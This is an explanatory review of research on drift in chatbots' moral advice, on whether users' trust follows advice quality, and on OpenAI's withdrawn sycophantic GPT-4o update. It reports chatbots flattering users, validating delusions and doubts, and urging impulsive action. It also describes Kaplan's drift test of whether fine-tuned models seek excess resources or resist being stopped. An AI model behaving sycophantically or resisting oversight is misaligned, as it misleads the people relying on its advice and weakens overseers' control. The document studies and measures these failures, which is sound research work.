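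These changes are still small in practical terms. The test's usual scoring gives 4 points to the top-ranked consideration in each story, then 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 50 points over the five stories. Claude's fall of 5.4 percentage points is therefore worth 2.7 ranking points, slightly less than the 3 it would have lost by replacing one second-ranked consideration in one story. All four chatbots also stayed in the test's highest category in every run. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments may have constrained Claude 4.1's reasoning, but this is a guess because they observed only its answers.

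The researchers tested all four chatbots in the last week of August 2025. This was a good way to compare versions, because any temporary conditions that week affected the old and new chatbots alike. But it can't show whether Claude 4 had changed since its release, because that would have required an earlier test of Claude 4.

Scores like these are easier to interpret against a fixed reference point. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) provides one by giving models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those people, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority, loyalty and sanctity. A tester who repeated the exercise after each release could see whether the new version's judgements had moved closer to the public's or further away.

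### One name, two months apart

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept for two hours and says the lifts in his building stop at whichever floor he thinks of. Graders recorded four kinds of helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3.

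The team ran its tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of a mid-August run that used the same 14 openings. Both runs used OpenAI's programming interface and the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest". Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT-4o at the same two times, and its balance hardly changed, which makes this result more convincing. If the simulated user or the grading had changed between August and October, ChatGPT-4o's results would probably have changed too. Each test had only fourteen conversations, but such a complete reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

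The size of the reversal is less certain because it comes from GPT-5's grades. People who graded the October conversations also found helpful behaviours more common than harmful ones, but by only 2.6 to one. GPT-5's ten-to-one ratio may therefore reflect how it grades as much as how the chatbot behaved.

The cause may have been a new model rather than a change in the serving layer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so the company can switch it to a different snapshot at any time. A developer who builds an advice app on such a name will receive each new version automatically, untested. Choosing a dated snapshot prevents this, although the serving layer can still change.

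Like Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently through the programming interface (API) and on the public website. In October, ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 on the website. ChatGPT-5's scores were much closer, at 1.95 and 2.26. A tester who monitors only the API could miss a change on the website or report one that ordinary users never experience.

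These conversations are very different from a question about a laptop, and a chatbot could become less willing to encourage delusions without changing its advice about promises. But the test measured flattery, which matters in both cases, and it shows how quickly a result can go out of date.

Huang treats the date on which a provider served the model as part of what he measured, along with the model's version and the settings of each request. He also separates a model's stance from its response biases, which helps testers identify what an update changed. If an update weakens a model's bias towards the word "no" but leaves its stance alone, some of its yes-or-no verdicts will flip. A tester who only counts flips may conclude that the model's moral views have changed. Measuring the bias and the stance separately on both dates will show the real cause.

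### A calibrated test for drift

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. In October 2026, Kaplan published a test for drift that works similarly. It measures whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task requires, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The test doesn't cover moral advice, but the method could work equally well with moral dilemmas.

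For each of the first two topics, he prepared 30 questions with six paraphrases each, making 180 prompts per topic. A separate language model labels each reply as acceptable or not. The measured drift is the difference in the percentage of acceptable replies between two versions of a model.

Before comparing versions, Kaplan runs a null test. He gives every prompt to the same version twice and compares the two sets of replies. Since the model hasn't changed, the true difference is zero and any difference he measures is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points on the questions about seeking resources. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

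The noise also determines how small a change the test can detect. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that the test would catch 80% of the time at the 5% significance level:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true change were exactly that large, the measurement would fall short half the time, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. These are the results for the questions about seeking resources:

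| Model | Usual share of acceptable replies | Smallest detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | about 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 63% | 8 to 11 points |

The test is most sensitive when a model nearly always gives the same kind of reply, because there is less random variation to hide a change. Asking more questions also makes the test more sensitive, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many. A better grader would help very little, since the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models.

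The grader can be biased, as long as its bias is the same on both dates. If it always scores long replies too high, most of the error cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. This doesn't work if the grader changes between the two dates, so a tester should use a model with fixed weights, as Kaplan did, and keep the old replies to grade them again.

Kaplan's method doesn't require access to a model's weights or internal activity, so anyone who can send questions to a model can use it, including outsiders who test closed models. However, Kaplan tested only two small open models and none of the updates that providers make. He could also run the old and new versions on the same server, which outsiders usually can't do because the old version may be gone. This matters because when he ran the same unmodified model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about three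 points, as much as the smallest drift his test can detect.

If the test finds no change, the tester should report how large a change it could have missed. For example, the tester could report that there was no change of more than three points, since the test can't show that there was no change at all.

### Changes that one setting hides

Kaplan then checked his test on changes of known strength. He trained copies of both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied how many were subtly harmful. The training also affected behaviour unrelated to medicine, but in Qwen the effect depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered.

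| Share of harmful answers in training | Change in acceptable replies, reasoning on | Change in acceptable replies, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers passed as unchanged with reasoning on but showed a clear change with reasoning off. It also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

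Reasoning may allow a model's original safety training to correct its first inclination. Kaplan also considers other explanations, and he doesn't know whether the effect is as strong in larger models. The practical risk is the same whatever the explanation. If a provider sends easy questions to a faster setting with little or no reasoning, the man's short question about a laptop may go there, while a tester's long, careful dilemma is answered with more reasoning. The tester should therefore run the questions in both settings.

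An overall score can also hide a change in one topic. In a preliminary run covering seven topics, the model trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on the questions about seeking resources. Moral advice could drift in the same way, getting worse on questions about elderly parents while staying the same on everything else.

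### Continuous evaluation without a calendar

*The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to watch for such changes through "continuous ethical evaluation". It writes moral scenarios, sends them to the models, scores the replies and uses the scores to adjust the next round. The researchers tried it on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek with 500 scenarios about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment.

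It also calculates a score for "temporal stability":

stability = 1 − average change in the overall score from one cycle to the next

If the overall score goes from 0.70 to 0.72 and then to 0.71, the average change is 0.015 and the stability is 0.985. But the formula measures change between feedback cycles, and the experimental set-up includes no dates or waiting period between them. A high stability score could therefore come from a single afternoon, so it can't show that a model's advice stayed the same from one month to the next.

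Running the pipeline every month wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the pipeline rewrites the scenarios as it runs. If the score changed between January and June, the tester couldn't tell whether the model or the questions had changed. The score is also an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

More seriously, Jamshidi and colleagues' pipeline may not detect when a verdict reverses. It measures "reasoning coherence" by converting the prompt and the reply into lists of numbers and calculating how similar they are. This mostly reflects whether the two texts are about the same subject. "Keep your promise to your uncle" and "Sell the laptop to the stranger" are both about the laptop, so they could get almost the same score. The pipeline also scores replies for toxicity and biased language, but neither piece of advice contains any.

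### A worked example

A simpler monitor would ask the same 200 dilemmas every month and count how many verdicts differ from the saved ones. Suppose that when nothing has changed, 5% of verdicts flip on repetition. The tester then expects 200 × 0.05 = 10 flips. The standard deviation, assuming that the dilemmas are independent, is:

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

After an update, the tester counts 24 flips, which is 14 more than expected, or about 4.5 standard deviations. If the model hadn't changed, the exact probability of 24 or more flips would be about 1 in 14,000. The update, or something else that happened at the same time, has almost certainly changed the advice.

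This conclusion depends on knowing the 5% accurately. If the tester had repeated the 200 dilemmas only once and seen 10 flips, the true noise floor could easily be 7% or 8%. Comparing 24 flips with a single earlier count of 10 gives a gap of only 2.5 standard deviations, because both counts are uncertain. Ten repetitions before the update would bring the gap back up to about 4.3. They take little effort, but the tester has to run them while the old version is still available.

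The dilemmas also have to differ enough from one another. Kaplan found that using paraphrases of the same question could triple the variance of a comparison. If the 200 dilemmas were really 40 dilemmas in five wordings each, and the variance tripled here too, the standard deviation would rise from 3.1 to 5.3 and the gap would shrink to 2.6 standard deviations.

About 10 of the 24 flips are probably noise. To find out which ones, the tester can ask the new version each of the 24 questions another five or ten times. A verdict that keeps coming out the new way has probably changed, while one that goes back and forth was never stable. The tester should also count refusals and evasive answers separately from reversed verdicts.

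Asking more questions would make the monitor more sensitive, possibly more sensitive than anyone needs. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested most of its models, including dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 50,000 scenarios. With that many independent scenarios, a tester could detect a shift of less than one percentage point in how often a model prefers a given option, though few users would notice a shift that small.

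### False alarms over a year

Regular testing also increases the chance of a false alarm, because every test can produce one. Suppose the tester raises an alarm whenever a result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. If nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4% for each monthly test. With 200 dilemmas and a 5% noise floor, this raises the threshold from 16 flips to 20. The 24 flips in the example would still count as a change.

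But a stricter threshold misses more real changes. An alternative is to keep the threshold at 16, repeat the whole test immediately whenever a result reaches it, and raise an alarm only if the second result also reaches it. The table compares these rules. The last column assumes an update that doubles the flip rate to 10%.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting the update in one monthly test |
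|---|---|---|
| 16 or more flips | 42% | 86% |
| 20 or more flips | 3% | 53% |
| 16 or more flips, then again in an immediate repeat | 2% | 73% |

The first figure is 42% and not 46% because flips come in whole numbers, so the chance of a false alarm on each test can't be set at exactly 5%. Sixteen or more flips occur by chance 4.4% of the time. The repeat rule does best because it collects extra data only when there is a reason to. All these figures are calculated as if the tests were independent. This is only roughly true if the tester compares every month with the same saved answers, because an unusual saved answer would produce a flip month after month. Saving the majority verdict from several repetitions reduces this problem.

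Dividing the results by topic makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks five topics every month at the 5% level runs 60 tests a year and has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. But Kaplan's preliminary run shows why looking only at the total would be unwise. The tester could choose in advance the one or two topics where bad advice would do the most harm, and correct for multiple tests on those topics.

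Detecting gradual change requires comparing new answers with the original ones, not just with last month's. If 1% of the 200 verdicts change permanently each month, the monthly comparison shows only two extra flips, which can't be distinguished from noise. After a year, about 23 verdicts will differ from the originals for this reason alone.

### When the change is an improvement

An alarm shows that the advice has changed, but the new advice may be better. On Kirgis and colleagues' measures, ChatGPT-5 behaved far better in October than in August. A drift monitor would have raised an alarm about that improvement, just as it would about a decline.

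An update can also improve advice by making it more consistent, which flip counts don't measure. If the old version gave conflicting answers to 5% of dilemmas when asked repeatedly and the new version does so for only 2%, the tester will see the improvement only by repeating the questions on the new version too. The tester needs to do this anyway to get the new noise floor for future comparisons.

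Someone has to judge whether the changed verdicts are better, which raises all the difficulties of judging moral advice. The task is smaller, though, since a panel can read 24 pairs of replies in an afternoon, without being told which version produced each reply. The panel will probably agree about clear cases, such as the carer and the £50. It may well disagree about whether the woman should move her father into a care home, in which case the tester can report only that the advice on that question has changed.

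## Whether users' trust follows the quality of the advice

Monitoring can show that a chatbot's advice has got worse, but this helps users only if they then rely on the chatbot less. In several psychology experiments on moral advice from AI, differences between advisers affected what people thought of the advisers much more than what they decided.

### A measure of discriminating reliance

Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. A simple measure that does is:

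discriminating reliance = share of good advice followed − share of bad advice followed

A user who follows 80% of the good advice and 70% of the bad advice scores 10 points. A user who follows all of the advice, or none of it, scores 0. A negative score means the user follows bad advice more often than good.

A user can also score 0 while accepting exactly as many replies as are good, if she chooses them at random.

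People can score well on this measure without using the advice at all. Suppose a woman ignores the chatbot and makes the right choice 85% of the time. If there are only two options, she will appear to follow 85% of the good advice and 15% of the bad, for a score of 70. To find out whether the advice affected people's choices, experimenters have to ask for their views before and after they see the advice, or compare them with people who received none.

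Experimenters can give different people opposite recommendations about the same case, which partly avoids having to decide which advice is good. If only one recommendation can be right and people follow both equally often, they score 0 for matching their trust to the quality of the advice, whichever recommendation is right.

### Following opposite advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was in December 2022, two weeks after its release. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. They attributed half the answers to ChatGPT and half to a "moral advisor". In the footbridge dilemma, the advice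 reversed the majority's verdict.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, describe a second experiment, which they ran in May 2023 with two of the old answers. It used only the footbridge dilemma, and half of the participants saw the verdict without ChatGPT's argument for it. These are the results for the 1,269 people in the analysis:

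| Named adviser | Reply | Agreed when told to push | Agreed when told not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Verdict and argument | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| ChatGPT | Verdict only | 77% | 77% | 0 points |
| Moral adviser | Verdict and argument | 75% | 82% | 7 points |
| Moral adviser | Verdict only | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

The last column shows the group's discriminating reliance if pushing the man is wrong. If pushing is right, the scores change sign, but they are close to zero either way. Most people reject pushing when nobody advises them, so the advice to push must have changed many minds.

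Both experiments probably overstate the influence of advice. The researchers analysed only people who could later identify the adviser and the recommendation, which left 767 of the 1,851 participants in the first experiment. People who had skimmed the advice and ignored it were therefore more likely to be excluded. The footbridge dilemma is also unfamiliar and difficult, so people may hold their views about it less firmly than their views about promises.

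People underestimated this influence. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts they said they would have reached on their own differed depending on which advice they had read. So asking users whether a chatbot has swayed them is an unreliable way to find out.

### An adviser's record and its influence

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas in three studies of British adults. One is the laptop case, in which an uncle expects to pay $200 and an online buyer offers $300. A GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 wrote four sentences of advice for each option. The altruistic advice about the laptop appealed to trust and integrity, while the selfish advice suggested that the uncle would "likely understand your decision as a smart financial move".

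In Study 1, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People rated Shields as more reliable than the AI and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. But the advice influenced answers about equally under either name. Answers after altruistic advice differed from answers after selfish advice by about 13 points for one adviser and 15 for the other.

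Study 2 tested whether people take account of an adviser's record. First, 490 people judged either the laptop case or a dilemma about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. For example, when one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the poor version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

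After three such exchanges, AdviceAI gave its view on the original dilemma, and people judged the dilemma again. This time everyone saw one of the sensible-looking passages from Study 1. The table shows the average shifts implied by the researchers' statistical model. Positive numbers are shifts towards the altruistic option.

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after selfish advice | Gap |
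|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

People rated the quality of the absurd advice at −33 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful advice. At the end, they still called the absurd advice less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow it. But it had changed their judgments at least as much as the useful advice had.

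The last reply was sensible, and a good argument is still good when it comes from an unreliable source. That defends these people only if they were judging the argument for themselves, which Study 2 alone can't establish.

The selfish advice also produced the larger average change, although people thought less of it. This doesn't show that they preferred bad advice, because the selfish advice had more room to move people if most of them already leaned towards the altruistic option, as they did in Study 3.

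### What a missing difference can establish

The main results of Studies 1 and 2 are null interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another, for example that advice has more influence when it comes from a philosopher. The researchers didn't detect such a dependence but, as with a drift test that finds no change, it matters how large a difference the data can't rule out.

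In Study 1, the answer is a large one. The gap between the two advisers' influence was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

2.1 ± 1.96 × 5.5, or about −9 to 13 points

The advice itself had an effect of only 13 to 15 points, so the study is compatible with the two advisers having equal influence, but also with one having far more than the other.

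In the first experiment by Krügel and colleagues, naming a chatbot as the source may well have weakened the advice. In the footbridge dilemma, the moral adviser's recommendation changed the share who approved of pushing by 55 points (72% against 17%), while ChatGPT's changed it by 38 (63% against 25%). The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and Krügel and colleagues describe the two influences as almost the same.

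Study 2 is more informative. The gap in the table was 5.3 points smaller after useful advice than after absurd advice, with a standard error of 5.1. At 95% confidence, a good record could have increased the adviser's influence by at most about 5 points, or roughly a fifth. So a small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least for a record of three replies on other subjects.

### Deferring to a verdict or weighing the reasons

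Users can respond to the quality of advice either by giving more weight to advisers with a good record or by judging each reply on its reasons.

The first is a form of deference, which means accepting a claim because of who made it, as laypeople do with physicists' claims. Landes and colleagues contrast this with a friend who talks you out of buying an expensive mountain bike by pointing out that your ride to work is five flat miles. You don't need to trust the friend's taste in bikes, because you can see that the reason is good.

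Many philosophers think deference is worse in ethics than in physics, because a person who defers about eating meat doesn't come to understand why it might be wrong. Deference also poses a practical problem, because the person has to keep track of how reliable the adviser is.

Study 3 tested whether the reasons given with the advice were what persuaded people. This time, all 663 participants saw the useful version of AdviceAI, which recommended the selfish option. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. A second read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the length similar. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

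Without reasons, the recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons, it moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. With absurd reasons, it moved them 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough", and stop when they see an obvious warning sign.

That is plausible, but Study 3 supports it less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The published statistics imply that good reasons added 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. At the top of that range, good reasons would have doubled the effect of the recommendation. The neutral summary also repeated that the laptop could sell for $300, the main reason for the selfish choice, so people in that group may have weighed this reason for themselves.

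The backward shift after absurd reasons is also uncertain. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted it when they registered the study, and no group judged the dilemma twice without advice. If people move towards the altruistic option whenever they reconsider, the absurd advice may simply have had no effect. But it clearly persuaded people less than the bare recommendation did, so they paid some attention to what they read.

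The 1,269-person experiment makes the result about good reasons more convincing. People found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice as a way out and justify their choice afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed the advice found the same words more plausible when they were attributed to ChatGPT than to a moral adviser. These people may have rated ChatGPT's advice higher to make up for the chatbot's lack of authority, or they may have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised. The published version, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

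Some evidence suggests that people are more selective. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. The advice's influence depended on how useful people found it and whether it fitted accepted norms. If people resist advice that breaks a norm they hold, they have some protection from bad advice. This protection is weakest where norms conflict or the user is unsure, which is when people are most likely to ask.

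None of these experiments tested the kind of bad advice that users are most likely to get. Chatbots rarely give absurd reasons, such as the feelings of laptops. Their bad advice is more likely to leave out something important, and participants who noticed the absurd reasons might have missed such an omission.

### Whether AI advisers are trusted more or less than people

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found in four studies with 2,604 participants that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even people who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) also found lower trust in AI among 6,896 people in 12 countries, but they still tended to move their judgments towards its advice.

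*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported the opposite result for trust. The researchers gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.35, a large difference (d = 0.92).

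The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In Study 1 by Landes and colleagues, the text was identical and only the name changed, so the ratings measured what people think of AI itself. In the donation experiment, the advice differed. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and usually gave facts about the charity, while the human advisers wrote 65 words. People may distrust AI in general and still be impressed by what it writes, which would also explain why readers in Dillion's study who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's.

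A 2026 Wharton study fits this explanation. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but they feel more positive about it once they see how good it can be. This result is about attitudes, so it doesn't contradict Study 2, where the adviser's record affected how people rated AdviceAI but had no detectable effect on its influence. Both studies suggest that people's opinions of an AI adviser respond to its quality, but it is unclear whether their reliance on it does too.

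### From ratings to decisions

The donation experiment measured a decision with real money at stake. These were the average amounts people chose to give:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was significant, so the adviser people trusted much more didn't detectably change what they gave. But given the statistics, talking to ChatGPT could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by £1. Maier and colleagues' Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" of ChatGPT's advice by only 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence.

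The advisers may also have given people little reason to change their plans. An adviser who mostly endorses the plan a person already has can earn trust without changing the decision. A grader judged that ChatGPT had affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Advisers who suggested an amount recommended about £36 on average, whether they were human or AI. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for its decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it apparently adapted to the people it was advising.

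Other studies have found at most a weak link between trust and behaviour. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants. People who worried more about making mistakes were more easily influenced by ChatGPT and by experts, but their trust in AI made no difference. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of a charity's chatbot, found that each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations. However, that chatbot was asking for money rather than giving advice, and people who already wanted to give may have trusted it more for that reason.

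### Advice that people took home

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group.

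People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as other advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it, and the rate did not detectably depend on how consequential or hard to reverse the advised action was. The researchers see this as a possible failure of calibration. It could be one, since people should want better evidence before acting on advice that could end a marriage. But if the advice was equally good in serious cases, following it equally often wasn't necessarily a mistake.

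The trial can't settle whether users' trust follows the quality of the advice, because it measured how often people followed advice but not whether they would reject bad advice. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and GPT-4o had produced very few (0.09% of its messages). The 76% is therefore roughly the rate at which people follow advice that is at least safe. The figure also depends on people's own reports, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway.

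Following the advice had no clear lasting benefit. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. Well-being is a poor measure of moral advice, since keeping a promise can be right and still cost £100, but the result is a reason not to assume that advice is good because people often follow it.

Trust may also grow through habit. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or knew about the user from a survey. Changes in how competent and useful people found the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than from this personal knowledge. Growing trust could be reasonable, since five good conversations are some evidence that an adviser is good. To find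 out, researchers would have to test whether trust also grows when the advice is poor.

### When worse advice earns more trust

Flattery can make users trust worse advice more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the readers. In the second, people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or more critical.

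| Effect of flattering advice, compared with the other kind | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. If Reddit's readers were right about the imagined quarrels, people gave higher ratings to the worse advice. An app's developers who chose between two models by asking users which they preferred would then tend to pick the one that gave worse advice.

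The second experiment is closer to real use but harder to interpret. Nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. Both experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and the donation experiment shows that attitudes towards an adviser can change without any detectable change in behaviour. Still, the flattering chatbot made people less willing to make amends in both. Stanford (2026), summarising the version published in *Science*, also reports that users became less empathetic but preferred the agreeable AI.

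The evidence on whether flattery makes people follow advice is mixed. In the AI Security Institute's trial, an overall measure of sycophancy didn't predict who followed the advice. Flattery on its own did predict this, but the researchers found that link only by searching the data afterwards.

### What might help

Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to stop them from following it. Krügel's and Landes's teams both tested this, and people still followed the advice, though the label may have weakened its influence somewhat. A general warning may not be enough either. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the advice with caution, and most still reported following it. Every participant was warned, so we can't tell how much the warning helped.

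A chatbot could also state how uncertain it is, though the experiments by Landes, Krügel, Maier and Cheng didn't test this. Stating uncertainty would help only if the chatbot were less sure when its advice was worse. If it added the same doubts to every reply, users might follow 60% of the good advice and 50% of the bad, instead of 80% and 70%. They would rely on it less, but their discriminating reliance (the difference between the two percentages) would still be 10 points.

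Krügel and colleagues proposed in 2023 that chatbots should give arguments on both sides, or that users should learn to ask for them, but they didn't test either idea. The later experiments give some reason to doubt that this would help, since supporting arguments had little effect beyond that of the verdict alone. Opposing arguments could work differently. For example, if the chatbot mentions that the uncle may have turned down another laptop, the man learns of a possibility he can check.

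No one has tested whether publishing test records improves users' reliance on moral advice either. The closest evidence is Study 2, in which seeing an adviser recommend potted plants for a dispute at work did not reduce its influence. A score on a website probably wouldn't either. But Study 2 gave participants no choice of adviser, and a record could still help people choose which chatbot to ask.

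Changing the advice is the remedy with the most direct support. In Cheng's experiments, people who used the less flattering chatbot were more willing to repair their relationships, and they didn't have to learn anything about AI first. They also rated that chatbot lower, so a company that made this change might lose users to a more flattering competitor.

A proper test of the other remedies would give people either good advice or believable bad advice, with or without the remedy. Suppose a remedy cut the share of people who follow bad advice from 70% to 60% and left good advice at 80%, which would raise discriminating reliance from 10 points to 20. If each person judged one reply, an experiment would need about 600 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The total of about 2,400 people is nearly four times as many as in the largest of Landes's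 studies.

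## Who repeats the checks and what follows a failure

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of the company's own tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong, but it is more believable because much of it is unflattering to the company.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a family quarrel on Wednesday, Saturday and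 the following Monday could have used three different systems, all called GPT-4o.

### What the release tests missed

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

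Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. A flattering model would be expected to do well in such a test, since people in Cheng's experiments gave flattering advice higher ratings. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was likely to miss any fault that people enjoyed.

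Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. The company had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It released the model because the test results were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, so even in hindsight we can't tell whether their unease was reliable enough to act on. It would have been better to find out what was bothering them. Describing some quarrels to the model from each side, as Cheng's team did, might have settled the matter before the release.

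OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It would also treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it couldn't measure them well. The company admitted that it hadn't focused on people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", and said it would make this part of its safety work. These changes did not end the problem. A year later, Klem and Peters still found the public ChatGPT siding with both narrators in many quarrels.

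### Who could run a standing audit

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a more regular way of checking. In ethics-based auditing, an auditor follows a structured process to assess whether an organisation or system behaves consistently with a given set of principles. The auditor doesn't have to decide which moral theory is correct. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy. An auditor could therefore have failed the April update for being sycophantic without deciding who was right in anyone's quarrel.

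This approach lets a company choose principles that are easy to meet. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does. An audit against such principles would show that the company follows them, but not that its chatbot gives good advice.

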